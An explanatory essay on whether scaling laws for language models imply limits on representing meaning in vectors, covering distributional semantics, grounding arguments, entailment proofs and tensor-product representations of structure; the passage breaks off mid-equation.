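# Do scaling laws for language models imply limits on representing meaning in vectors?

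## What is the claim about vectors, meaning and scale?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. It contains billions of numbers, called parameters, which developers set by running the program over a very large body of writing and adjusting them until it predicts the next word better. Inside the model, words and passages take the form of lists of numbers, called vectors. Developers have improved these models largely by making them bigger and training them on more text, which is known as scaling. Some critics think this approach will not lead to reasoning. They believe that a list of numbers derived from patterns in text cannot carry meaning, however long the list or large the body of text.

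People who make this claim mean different things by it, and some versions are much easier to defend than others.

### How text becomes vectors

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. For example, after Hamlet's "To be or not to", a model might give "be" the highest probability (Millière and Buckner 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). To produce a longer text, the program adds a likely token to the end and repeats the calculation.

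A neural network can only do arithmetic, so each token has to be represented by numbers. The distributional hypothesis, an idea from 1950s linguistics, still shapes how the field chooses them. It holds that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts, so a record of a word's contexts can stand in for its meaning. *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning* (Grindrod, Porter and Hansen, 2024) illustrates this with made-up counts of how often three words occur near "paws", "bark" and "wing". The counts are 50, 77 and 3 for "dog"; 48, 4 and 2 for "cat"; and 0, 10 and 47 for "bird".

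Each of these lists is a vector with three entries, or dimensions, and one can picture it as an arrow in ordinary space. A real vocabulary has many thousands of words, so the same method gives each word a vector with many thousands of dimensions.

The dot product compares two vectors by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. For "dog" and "cat" it is 50×48 + 77×4 + 3×2 = 2,714, and for "cat" and "bird" it is 134. Singh (2024), in *Natural Language Processing*, a set of lecture slides, notes that the dot product is highest for similar vectors and zero for perpendicular ones, but that it favours long vectors. If a word occurs twice as often in the same contexts, its counts and dot products double, but its meaning doesn't change. Dividing by the lengths of both vectors removes this bias and gives the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 0.61 for "dog" and "cat",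 0.21 for "dog" and "bird", and 0.06 for "cat" and "bird". "Dog" is closer to "bird" than "cat" is almost entirely because "bark" sometimes occurs near "bird", as it would in real text that mentions tree bark.

Around 2013, with a program called word2vec, researchers largely stopped building vectors from counts and trained a small network to produce them instead. One version predicts a missing word from the words on either side of it. In an example from Grindrod and colleagues, the vocabulary has 10,000 words and the network's middle layer has 300 units, so each word has 300 connections to that layer. Training adjusts the strengths of these connections to improve the predictions, and a word's 300 strengths then serve as its vector, or embedding. Pavlick (2021), in *Semantic Structure in Deep Learning*, describes embeddings as compressed approximations of the counts. Their entries no longer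 correspond to particular neighbouring words, but embeddings do better than counts across many tasks.

Word2vec still gives "bark" a single vector, whether it means a dog's bark or a tree's. The remedy is to use the surrounding words to work out the meaning. In *No meaning, no how* (2020), a blog post about the language model GPT-3, William Benzon traces this idea to Warren Weaver's 1949 memorandum on machine translation. Weaver observed that a reader can't tell from the word "fast" alone whether it means rapid or motionless, but can if they see enough of the words around it.

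The transformer, the dominant design for language models, does this by starting from one fixed embedding per token and revising it layer by layer. Each layer computes a query, a key and a value vector from each token's current vector. For each token, it takes the dot products of the token's query with the keys of the tokens in its context and turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1. It then uses the weighted average of the value vectors to update the token's vector. Many such operations run side by side in each layer, and the next layer repeats the procedure on the results. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", a sentence from Millière and Buckner, the vector for "it" can take in information from "class" in this way. The vector for one position at one layer is called a hidden state, and the number of entries in it is the model's width.

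Researchers disagree about how far this departs from counting neighbours. Grindrod and colleagues think that transformers are still distributional models at their core, because they start from a vector that captures a word's distribution in text. Pavlick puts more weight on the change. Older models began with word vectors and combined them into sentences by an explicit rule, whereas newer ones learn to process whole sentences, and any representations they have of single words emerge in the process. On Pavlick's reading, an objection to word2vec does not automatically apply to a transformer.

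Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token. To evaluate the model, developers run it on text that was not used in training. At each position, they take the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next and compute the negative of its natural logarithm. This is the surprise, measured in nats. It is 0 if the model gave the correct token a probability of 1, 0.69 if the probability was one half, and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The pretraining loss is the average surprise over all positions. Its exponential is the perplexity, so a loss of 0.69 means a perplexity of 2, the uncertainty of a coin toss. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that gives the loss as a function of the model's size, the amount of text or the amount of computation. Developers can use it to estimate a large model's loss before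 training it.

### The argument in four steps

Put as carefully as its critics' writings allow, the claim runs like this:

1. Language models represent text by vectors, which they learn from patterns of words.
2. Vectors of that sort lack something that meaning requires.
3. Reasoning needs the missing thing.
4. A larger model, or one with more text, only achieves a better fit to the same patterns, so scale cannot supply the missing thing.

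If all four claims are true, scaling alone will never produce a model that reasons. The argument is valid, provided that "something" means the same thing in each claim.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, agrees with the premise that scaling is all one kind of fit, but he sees this as a reason to expect more from better prediction. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) describes modern AI as mostly a matter of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a single predictor on a very large body of data. The philosophers Millière and Buckner warn critics against the "redescription fallacy", which is to argue that because developers train a model to predict tokens, it only predicts tokens and so cannot reason. The training objective does not fully describe what the trained system does. For example, a model trained only to predict text may learn to translate, because translating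 helps it predict some texts.

After pretraining, developers train chatbots further on example conversations and human judgements of their answers, often using reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs. Grindrod and colleagues concede in a footnote that this further training departs from the purely distributional picture. The argument therefore fits a model that has only been pretrained better than it fits the chatbots people use.

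### What might be missing

One candidate is grounding, a link between words and the world. Someone who tried to learn a foreign language from a dictionary written entirely in that language would find each word defined only by other unfamiliar words, and would never learn what any of them refer to. A model that learns only from text seems to be in the same position, and some linguists and philosophers conclude that its words mean nothing.

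Structure is another. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" contain the same words, and someone who understands one can understand the other. In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called this regularity systematicity. According to *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025), they took it as evidence that thought has parts and rules for combining them, and thought it very unlikely to emerge in a system without such structure. Vectors looked unpromising because the sum of the vectors for "John", "loves" and "Mary" is the same for both sentences.

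The third candidate is capacity, since a vector of fixed length may be too short to keep everything a passage says distinct. Karlgren and Kanerva (2021), in *Semantics in High-Dimensional Space*, report that a model with too few dimensions becomes noisy because it has to compress its data too much, and that researchers have found workable lengths by trial on language tasks rather than from any principle.

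Each of these candidates raises a different problem for the argument. Vectors learned from text alone plausibly do lack grounding, in the sense of direct contact with the world, but it is not obvious that all reasoning needs such contact, since a proof about prime numbers concerns nothing that anyone can see or touch. Few people doubt that reasoning needs structure, but they disagree about whether trained vectors lack it. Lack of room is hard to reconcile with the premise about scale, because developers can increase width when they build a larger model. It would block progress only if the room that reasoning needs grew faster than anyone could add it. If a critic relies on grounding to show that vectors lack something, and then on structure to show that reasoning needs it, the conclusion does not follow, because grounding and structure are different things.

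### Benzon and Fodor

As a graduate student in English in the 1970s, William Benzon studied computational linguistics in a group that represented meaning with hand-drawn networks of concepts. In 2020 he published a working paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion parameters. The paper's second part comes from *No meaning, no how*. Benzon points out that a word has a spelling, a pronunciation, meanings and connotations, but GPT-3's training text contains only the spellings, without the concepts or the things in the world that the words refer to. However one manipulates the spellings, he argues, "you're not going to get a scintilla of meaning", and users supply any meaning they find in the output.

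Benzon then complicates this. People wrote those texts while dealing with the world, so the order of the words bears traces of both their minds and the world, which Benzon calls "entanglement". Benzon ends the post by admitting that the critique from first principles seems unassailable, but so does the fact that the systems work. The rest of the working paper tries to accommodate both. It treats the mind as a space of very many dimensions in which each concept is a point, and a text as a path through that space. In this view, GPT-3 reconstructs the paths from the order and spacing of words. Benzon therefore does not object to vectors as a format for meaning. According to the paper, GPT-3 lacks a body with senses, shaped by millions of years of evolution. Benzon would also like to add explicit mental models of the kind that his old research group built.

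Benzon offers much less on scale. In *GPT-3 for (not so) Dummies* (2020), Benzon predicts that models with more parameters may gain power for a while but will approach an asymptote, a level that a curve nears and never passes, while using very large amounts of electricity. This prediction reads as a hunch. Nothing in Benzon's account of spellings and concepts implies the asymptote, so a reader could accept everything Benzon writes about meaning and still reject the prediction.

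In *Intrinsic limitations of GPT-4 and other large language models*, James Fodor (2023) of the University of Melbourne argues that transformers learn complex associations between words without forming the "structured, flexible, multimodal representations of word meaning" that humans have. Because they learn no explicit symbols, he argues, they struggle to apply abstract rules to new combinations of familiar elements. He gives invented facts as a symptom, since a model that stores only associations produces true and false sentences by the same process, and he expects no easy fix. One online bibliography wrongly lists the essay under the name of Jerry Fodor, a philosopher who made related arguments.

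Much of Fodor's evidence comes from tests designed to trip models up, several of which he collects in *Line Goes Up?* (2025). GPT-4 scored zero on two of five variants of a task about other people's false beliefs and close to 100% on slightly different forms of the task. ChatGPT changed between 20% and 40% of its answers when researchers reworded the questions. These results are good evidence that the models of the time relied on surface cues. They are weaker evidence about vectors, because a model might fail through habits picked up from its training data even if its vectors could hold the right structure. In the 2023 essay, Fodor knew of no tests of GPT-4 on combining elements by rule. His argument relies heavily on an inference from its architecture that it would improve on earlier models without solving the problem completely.

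Fodor also argues that, regardless of what vectors can represent, language models would have to stop growing within a few years because training costs were rising so steeply and good text was running out so fast.

### What "limit" means, and what a loss curve can show

Benzon's asymptote and Fodor's two arguments use the idea of a limit in different ways. A limit in principle means that no model of a given kind, however large, could have a certain ability. Millière and Buckner mention proofs from complexity theory that transformers cannot solve certain problems unless their designers change the architecture or the way it runs. Fodor's claim about representation is also of this kind, though he means only the current approach and expects that other kinds of system could do better. A limit at a given size is much milder, and means that a model of one width cannot hold what a wider one can. A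 practical limit arises when a large enough model is possible but nobody can afford the computation, electricity or text it needs. Fodor's argument from cost and Benzon's complaint about power bills concern practical limits.

A loss curve, the plot of pretraining loss against size, data or computation, gives direct evidence about the two milder kinds. If a developer keeps adding text at a fixed width until the loss stops falling, and a wider model trained on the same text does better, then width was the bottleneck. The slope of the curve shows how much more computation the next reduction in loss will take, and multiplying that by the price of computation gives the cost of better prediction. The cost of better reasoning can be worked out this way only if reasoning and prediction improve together.

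A loss curve can also refute a forecast that progress is about to stop. In November 2026 Pachocki published the loss of the base models (models before further training) that OpenAI had built since GPT-3.5, measured on company code that the models had not trained on. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), writing for the evaluation group METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the numbers as confirmation that pretraining has not plateaued. They do count against an asymptote in the near term, at least for predicting code. But the chart plots loss against date, not model size, so it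 cannot separate the effect of scale from that of better methods or data. Comparing companies is harder still. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, objected that Anthropic's models split each word into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token without making them better predictors.

Scaling curves are poor evidence for a limit in principle on what vectors can represent. Every measurement comes from a model of finite size, so researchers can only extrapolate to infinite size and data and see whether some loss remains. Part of any remaining loss must come from the text itself, since many words can reasonably follow "My favourite animal is the" and no amount of understanding picks out one. Another part might come from something that vectors cannot hold, but a single loss figure does not separate the two. The loss also reflects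 a missing ingredient of meaning only if that ingredient helps predict words. An ingredient that does not help could be absent even if the loss fell as low as the text allows. If the ingredient does help, training pushes the model towards acquiring it or a working substitute, so a critic who claims that vectors cannot represent it has to explain why training must fail to produce either.

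## Can a model learn meaning from word patterns alone?

The grounding objection is about where a model's knowledge comes from, so it would apply whatever form that knowledge took. A program that learned only from text but stored the results as logical formulas would face the same objection as one that stores vectors.

### The octopus and the dictionary

The best-known version of the objection is a 2020 story by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Two English speakers live on neighbouring desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on land, but it is extremely good at finding statistical patterns and learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering both people itself.

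Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate. The octopus has only the words, so they conclude that it has not learned what any of them mean, and that a model trained only on text cannot learn this either. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the conclusion but explain well why more messages would not help. Knowing how "coconut" goes with other words would not help the octopus work out which object is a coconut, because it doesn't know what those other words refer to.

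Bender and Koller also expected the octopus to fail, and so reveal itself, if an islander asked how to build a coconut catapult. Language models now answer such questions plausibly, so Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) retell the story in *The Vector Grounding Problem* with an octopus that the islanders might never detect. Scaling up cannot refute this version, since an octopus with more messages to study would only become a better mimic. But this version is also a much weaker premise about reasoning. If the octopus answers every question as well as a person would, then good answers don't require whatever it lacks.

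Coelho Mollo and Millière use the story to introduce the vector grounding problem. It extends the argument about a dictionary in an unknown language, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad made in 1990 against programs that manipulate symbols. A language model computes with vectors, which are less arbitrary than symbols because they reflect how people use words. But they still only relate tokens to other tokens, so replacing symbols with vectors does not connect the system to anything outside language.

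Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things that researchers call grounding. Sensorimotor grounding links a word to sights, sounds and movements, relational grounding links it to other words, communicative grounding links it to the shared understanding that two speakers reach in conversation, and epistemic grounding links it to entries in a database. Each of these four ties one representation to another, which leaves open what connects the second representation to the thing it is about. Only referential grounding, which ties a representation directly to that thing, avoids this problem.

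Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a system needs neither images nor a body for referential grounding, and that having them would not guarantee it. They imagine an implant that records everything a person perceives and does from birth, and a network trained on millions of these recordings. The network would link its representation of a football to the look of a pitch and the movement of a kick. Yet it would still learn as a language model does, by predicting the next item in a record that other people produced through their own dealings with the world. The recordings carry far more information about the world than text does, but that is a difference of degree.

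Coelho Mollo and Millière base their positive account on philosophical theories of what makes a mental state about something. The state has to carry information about the thing, as smoke carries information about fire, and the system has to use that information. The state also needs a history of selection or learning that gives it the function of carrying the information. Without that function it could not malfunction, and a representation must be able to be wrong. For example, some neurons in the visual system evolved to detect edges, so they misrepresent the scene when they fire and no edge is there. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some language models also meet these conditions, particularly those further trained with human feedback. The clearest case is when judges reward true answers, since training then preserves certain internal states because they led to correct statements about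 the world. On this account, a larger model trained on more text would pick up more information about the world, but the function of its states would depend on how developers trained it.

### Meaning as a role among concepts

Piantadosi and Hill deny that reference is what gives words their meaning. People talk sensibly about justice, perpetual motion machines and what the king of San Francisco would do if there were one. A treaty stays in force even if someone destroys the paper. Their best example is the postage stamp. Stamps could be made of glass, be larger than a house, or consist of a pheromone that intelligent ants put on their letters, and a person who knows the word would accept all of these as stamps without having considered them before. They all have the same role, in that someone pays for them and attaches them to a letter so that it gets delivered. When credit cards changed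 what counts as payment, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with one.

In philosophy, conceptual role theory holds that a term gets its meaning from its relations to other terms. The equation *f* = *ma*, a standard illustration, relates force, mass and acceleration to one another without defining each separately. Most people who use it can say little about what the three ultimately are, but nobody thinks the equation is meaningless.

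Piantadosi and Hill argue that text can teach such roles because people's concepts produced the text, just as astronomers could build a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon because gravity produced the moon's movements. They also mention a 1980 result by Packard and colleagues, who showed that one can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a system with many dimensions from a record of just one of them. They use this only as an analogy, to show that intuition is a poor guide to what a learner could recover from text. Benzon similarly observed that word order contains traces of the world, but drew a gloomier conclusion.

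If Piantadosi and Hill are right, we can tell whether a model has meanings only by looking at how its internal states relate to each other, not from its architecture, training data or objective. That removes the usual support for the second step of the critics' argument, which infers that vectors must lack something because of how they arise. Piantadosi and Hill concede that reference matters for some words, that the octopus is missing part of the concept of a coconut, and that models trained on images as well as text match human judgements better. But they regard these additions as improvements to something that already has meaning, just as people had a concept of water long before they knew it was H₂O.

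Coelho Mollo and Millière think that conceptual role is not enough, because indefinitely many networks of concepts are equally coherent and some further fact has to pick out the one that fits our world. A long, consistent fairy tale, for example, also gives every word in it a role. This seems to me a good objection if the question is what words are about, but a weaker one if the question is whether a model can reason, because "this letter needs a stamp" follows from "every letter needs a stamp" in the fairy tale too. On the conceptual-role view, scale should help, and Piantadosi and Hill cite a series of models up to GPT-3 in which the relations between word vectors matched human data increasingly well.

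### Do vectors learned from text match those learned from images?

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, identifies five positions. Bender and Koller hold that models have only syntax, that is, patterns in which words follow which. Søgaard doubts that many people would defend this if pressed, because a model can memorise only a small fraction of its training text and needs some other way to guess the rest. Piantadosi and Hill grant models inferential semantics, the relations between pieces of text, but not reference. Everyone else grants both but disagrees about where reference comes from. Some think it comes from the structure of the model's vectors, which resembles the structure of the world. Others think it comes from a chain of use that runs from the training text back to the thing, as a person's name runs back to a baptism. Coelho Mollo and Millière are among those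 who, on Søgaard's reading, grant reference only to chatbots, because people correct them. Søgaard thinks that models have both kinds of semantics, and that structure may fix the reference of colour words while chains of use fix that of proper names.

Søgaard objects to the chatbot-only view by imagining a pretrained model so good at conversation that training on feedback changes none of its parameters. The model and the chatbot are then identical, yet on this view only the chatbot refers to anything, and the same holds for every copy of either. Søgaard finds this absurd. A defender of the view could accept the result, since a perfect copy of a banknote is still a forgery. But identical models also reason identically, so the defender would have to admit that this kind of reference adds nothing to a model's ability to reason.

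Søgaard's main evidence that models learn reference comes from translation without a dictionary. Researchers train word vectors separately on English text and German text, with no translations to connect them. If "dog", "cat" and "wolf" lie in roughly the same arrangement as "Hund", "Katze" and "Wolf", a simple mapping can align the two spaces. The German word whose vector is then closest to an English word's vector is its likely translation. Researchers first found the mapping using a few dozen known pairs, such as numerals or loan words, and later found it without any pairs. In the later method, one network learns to move vectors from the first space into the second, while another learns to distinguish the moved vectors from the vectors already there. Training continues until the second network can no longer do so. Søgaard argues that this would be impossible if models had learned only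 syntax and relations between words, so they must have learned more.

The weak point is the claim that it would be impossible. English and German speakers talk about the same world, so the relations between their words should be similar, and these relations can match even if neither set connects to anything outside language. Piantadosi and Hill cite the same kind of result to support an account of meaning based on conceptual roles. A match between text and images is better evidence, because what a photograph shows depends on what was in front of the camera.

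Coelho Mollo and Millière report several studies on this question. Li, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard compared 12 language models trained only on text with 14 vision models and found a broad correspondence between their vector spaces. The two groups differed in design, training data and task, and Søgaard adds that aligning them took very little supervision. Liétard and colleagues tried to predict the coordinates of cities from language models' vectors. Every model did better than chance, and larger models did better. Patel and Pavlick showed models a few colour words with their numerical computer codes, then asked for the codes of other colour words. GPT-3 performed well. They ran a similar test with directions such as "left" and "north" in a small grid drawn with text characters. After a few examples, GPT-3 could handle new grids, even rotated ones, but smaller models could not.

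Søgaard concludes that as models get bigger and better, their representations converge on ones that line up with those of other languages, vision models and even brain recordings. Huh and colleagues had named this kind of convergence the platonic representation hypothesis in 2024. But the evidence about size is thin. Søgaard gives no alignment scores for models of different sizes and concedes that poor metrics compromise some of the earlier brain studies. The match is also not always easy to find. Søgaard and two co-authors titled a 2018 paper "Why is unsupervised alignment of English embeddings from different algorithms so hard?" The larger model did better on the colour and grid tests, but these tests cannot show how far the trend will go.

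Søgaard claims only weak reference for these models, meaning reference to some representation of the world, such as a space of images, rather than to the world itself. Coelho Mollo and Millière would reply that a link between two vector spaces is still a link between representations. Even so, the results change what the octopus story implies in practice, because an octopus whose word space already matched the layout of the visible world would need to see only a few labelled objects before it could find the coconut. Text alone would still leave something out, but a few labelled examples could supply it, and a larger model would need fewer of them.

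### Can a model learn what "every" means?

The objections so far do not address inference. In *Limits for Learning with Language Models*, Asher, Bhar and colleagues (2023) hold that knowing a word's meaning is knowing what follows from sentences that contain it, and they offer a proof that no language model, whatever its size, can learn this for the word "every".

They describe a world as a list: object 1 is blue, object 2 is blue, object 3 is not blue, and so on. A model that understands "Every object is blue" should tell which lists fit the sentence. In training, the model sees lists up to some length. To have learned "every", it must give a probability above some fixed threshold to all the lists that fit and no others, whatever their length, including infinite lists.

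The proof has two versions, each with its own assumption. The first uses the rule that a language model multiplies the probabilities of successive pieces of a text to get the probability of the whole. If the model gives each further "is blue" a probability of 0.9, then 44 more blue objects push the probability of the whole list below 0.01, and at 0.99 it takes 459. Asher and colleagues assume that the probability of a long enough list of blue objects will fall below any threshold, although the list fits "every object is blue" perfectly. The second version assumes that the model starts with no preference among possible rules. Lists of up to 100 objects cannot distinguish "every object is blue" from "the first 100 objects are blue". The next ten objects have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations of blue and not blue, and nothing in the training data favours the one in which all ten are blue.

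Asher and colleagues generalise the result with the Borel hierarchy, which ranks properties of endless lists by how hard they are to pin down. The easiest are those that a finite stretch of the list always settles, such as "the third object is blue". "Every object is blue" is harder, because one red object refutes it but no finite stretch can confirm it. A finite stretch can confirm "some object is red" but never refute it. All of these properties belong to the first level. "Red objects never stop turning up" belongs to the second, because no finite stretch can either confirm or refute it. Asher and colleagues summarise their theorem as a limit beyond the first level, but they prove the stricter result that models can't learn "every" or "some" either, only properties that a finite stretch always settles. Even for those, they argue, each model has a maximum length of stretch it can handle,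 which is generally lower for smaller models.

Both assumptions are open to doubt. A product of many probabilities need not approach zero. If a model becomes more confident as the list goes on, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on, the product never falls below 0.89. A model can also give the list a low probability and still answer "yes" when asked whether everything on it is blue. The other assumption, that the learner has no preference among rules, would prevent it from generalising from a finite sample about anything. People also learn "every" from finitely many examples. Real networks have preferences, which come from their design and training. The proof does not depend on vectors, so a system that stored symbols but learned in the same way would face the same limit.

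Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) concede part of this in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*. A learner can master a universal claim with a single change of mind, by assuming that it is true until a counterexample turns up. But this works only if the words keep the same meaning as the list gets longer, and they doubt that past use can guarantee that. The doubt comes from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Someone who has never added numbers of 57 or more might have meant "quus" by "plus", where quus gives the ordinary sum for smaller numbers and 5 for everything else. That person's past sums fit both meanings. But Kripke's example is a person, so his argument would count against people as well as language models. Barman and colleagues answer that other speakers keep correcting a person, while a model is tested on a fixed set of questions. That difference is in how people treat models,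 and developers could change it.

Their experiments are stronger evidence. They trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on sums with up to 20 digits and tested it on sums with 23 or 24 digits. It got none right. When they added a signal that marks which digits belong in the same column, it got 34% right, with no extra data or increase in size. In another test, they gave larger models an explicit step-by-step rule for addition. Accuracy for Qwen3-32B fell from 90% on five-digit numbers to 39% on 35-digit numbers, and for Llama-3.1-70B it fell from 82% to zero. People also make more mistakes in longer sums, so the decline alone does not show that a model has failed to grasp the rule. It is harder to explain in this way why Qwen3-32B followed the rule correctly in only 24 of the 90 five-digit sums it got right. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B are open models from 2025 and 2024, well behind the strongest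 systems of late 2026.

According to Asher and colleagues, their theorem holds for arbitrarily large models, but later models did better in their tests. BERT-large, an early language model, failed to spot the odd one out in any of five lists of two objects. RoBERTa-large, a later model, succeeded in four of eight lists with two to four objects and in none of 45 lists with five to ten. ChatGPT did better than either, though its answers varied from day to day. If the theorem's assumptions hold, more data and larger models will keep extending the length a model can handle but never remove the limit. That would be enough for most practical reasoning, which involves only finite lists.

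### Reading entailment off a perfect predictor

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, prove something close to the opposite. One sentence entails another if the second is true whenever the first is. For example, "John has at least two cats" entails "John has at least one cat", but the second does not entail the first. Merrill and colleagues ask whether someone who knew only the exact probability of every text could work out which sentences entail which.

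They begin with a very simple speaker, who picks at random from the sentences that are true. Suppose this speaker has just said that John has at least two cats. In every situation where that is true, he also has at least one, so the speaker is exactly as likely to say "at least one" next as to repeat "at least two". If the speaker has instead said "at least one", John may have only one cat, so the speaker is less likely to say "at least two" next than to repeat "at least one". In general, *x* entails *y* if and only if the text *xy* is exactly as probable as the text *xx*.

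Real people don't choose true sentences at random, so Merrill and colleagues repeat the proof for speakers who follow the principles of the philosopher Paul Grice, and try to be informative without wasting words. For such speakers *x* entails *y* exactly when

p(*xy*) / p(*x* end) = p(*yy*) / p(*y* end),

where "end" means that the speaker stops there. In words, saying *y* after *x* is as pointless as saying *y* twice. They also show that the choice of speaker is not essential. A relation of meaning can in principle be recovered from text probabilities as long as any difference in meaning changes the probability of some text, although this more general proof does not tell anyone how to recover it.

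The two proofs are compatible because they make different assumptions about learning. Merrill and colleagues assume a predictor that has every probability exactly right, while Asher and colleagues ask what a learner can get from a finite sample. Word patterns can therefore contain information about entailment even if a particular learner fails to extract it.

Merrill and colleagues also estimate how much text this would take. Testing entailment between four-word sentences by counting how often sentences occur would require about 10¹⁰ sentences, roughly the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-3. For ten-word sentences, the figure is about 10¹⁷. On their assumptions, each additional word multiplies the requirement by 21, so collecting more text won't make counting practical for long sentences. A language model can do better because it generalises from sentences it has seen to sentences it hasn't.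 In a toy language with seven possible utterances, a model that predicted each utterance from the previous two separated entailed from non-entailed pairs better than raw counts did. But they doubt that this would carry over to real models. Their formula depends on the probability of saying the same sentence twice, which people seldom do, so a model could achieve a very low loss and still get that probability wrong.

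In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) then tested the formula on real models, from GPT-2 with 117 million parameters to Llama 2 with 70 billion. It detected entailment well above chance on several large collections of sentence pairs, but in the opposite direction from the one predicted. The theory predicts that speakers avoid saying what they have already implied, but the models rated such sentences as more likely than others.

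The theory of speakers is probably at fault. Merrill, Wu and colleagues searched books, news, reviews and other text for sentences already entailed by the five sentences before them. These made up 0.24% to 1.88% of sentences, depending on the source, compared with a conservative estimate of about 0.001% for Grice's ideal speakers. People repeat themselves for emphasis and to summarize. One reviewer, for example, complains at length about watery oysters and then adds that the oysters were fairly disappointing. The original formula did work in the predicted direction for sentences with "and" and "or". People who have just said that they saw James rarely add that they saw James or Olivia.

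Across the large collections, models that predicted text better, with a lower loss per byte, separated entailed sentences from others more accurately. Accuracy also rose over time in Pythia-12B, whose developers released copies from many points in its training. The link between prediction and accuracy weakened in some cases when the researchers left out contradictory pairs. Their baseline used only sentence length, so it could not rule out that the models were partly responding to words shared between the sentences, which make a continuation more likely whether or not it is entailed.

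## Can vectors represent structured thoughts?

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that thought has parts and rules for combining them. Their claim is about the form a thought takes inside a system, whereas whether a model's probabilities track entailment is a question about its output. They were writing about human minds and the small neural networks of the 1980s, but people who doubt that language models can reason still rely on their argument.

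### Parts and rules

Fodor and Pylyshyn compare two simple machines. One has a tape and follows a single rule, which is to write P whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears on the tape. Given "A&B" it writes "A", and given "C&D" it writes "C". The rule also works on expressions the machine's designer never thought of, because it depends only on their shape. The other machine is a network in which one unit stands for "A&B" and excites another unit that stands for "A". It draws the same inference, but the unit for "A&B" doesn't contain the unit for "A". The "&" is only a label on the designer's diagram, and the network would run the same way under any other labels. Its connection from "A&B" to "A" doesn't make a connection from "C&D" to "C" more likely, so it has to learn each one separately from the statistics of its training.

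Compositionality is the principle that the meaning of a whole depends on the meanings of its parts and how they fit together. As *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* explains, Fodor and Pylyshyn require a word to make roughly the same contribution to every sentence it appears in, with exceptions such as idioms. This explains why thought is systematic and how a finite mind can think an unlimited number of thoughts.

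Fodor and Pylyshyn believed that networks could not have this unlimited range. A computer can use more tape without any change to its program, but adding units to a network changes its connections and therefore what it computes. This objection fits the networks of 1988 better than it fits transformers. A transformer computes a vector for every token and applies the same parameters at every position, so a longer text gives it more vectors to compute with and doesn't change its program. However, developers set a maximum length, and accuracy can drop well before a text reaches it, as it did in the long additions that Barman and colleagues tested.

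Similarity between vectors does not provide structure either. A network might represent a cup by a bundle of features, such as having a handle, and concepts that share features would then lie close together. Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that "has a handle" is not part of "cup" in the way that "Mary" is part of "John loves Mary". Word vectors have more regularity than shared features would suggest. *Semantics and Deep Learning* (Abzianidze, Bylinina and Paperno, 2024) describes taking the vector for "London", subtracting "UK", adding "France" and looking for the nearest word. This finds a relation between words in the vocabulary, but it doesn't show how to combine words into a thought.

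Adding features for roles isn't enough either. Suppose a network represents "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" by switching on "John as lover or hater", "loves", "Mary as loved or hated", and the corresponding features for "Bill hates Sally". The same features would also represent "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". A designer could add a feature for the one who loves Mary and another for the one who hates Sally, but the network would soon need about as many features as there are sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite an estimate that English has about as many well-formed twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe.

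### Who bites whom, in numbers

Suppose that the vector for "dog" is (1, 2) and the vector for "man" is (3, 1). The verb is the same in "dog bites man" and "man bites dog", so we can leave it out. Adding the two vectors gives (4, 3) for both sentences. No later step can recover who bit whom, because it receives the same input for both sentences.

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed fixing this by multiplying each word's vector by a vector for its role before adding. The result of each multiplication is a tensor product, a grid of every entry of the word's vector multiplied by every entry of the role's vector. Let the biter role be (0.6, 0.8) and the bitten role be (0.8, −0.6). Each has length 1, and their dot product is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. For "dog" as biter, the top row of the grid is 1×0.6 and 1×0.8, and the bottom row is 2×0.6 and 2×0.8.

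| | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| dog as biter | 0.6, 0.8 | 1.2, 1.6 |
| man as bitten | 2.4, −1.8 | 0.8, −0.6 |
| **dog bites man** (sum) | 3.0, −1.0 | 2.0, 1.0 |
| man as biter | 1.8, 2.4 | 0.6, 0.8 |
| dog as bitten | 0.8, −0.6 | 1.6, −1.2 |
| **man bites dog** (sum) | 2.6, 1.8 | 2.2, −0.4 |

The sums now differ. To find out who did the biting in "dog bites man", take the dot product of each row with the vector for the biter role. The top row gives 3.0×0.6 − 1.0×0.8 = 1, and the bottom row gives 2.0×0.6 + 1.0×0.8 = 2. The result is (1, 2), which is "dog". The vector for the bitten role gives (3, 1), which is "man", in the same way. This works for any words *f* and roles *r* because

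(*f*₁ ⊗ *r*₁ + *f*₂ ⊗ *r*₂) *r*₁ = *f*₁(*r*₁·*r*₁) + *f*₂(*r*₂·*r*₁) = *f*₁,

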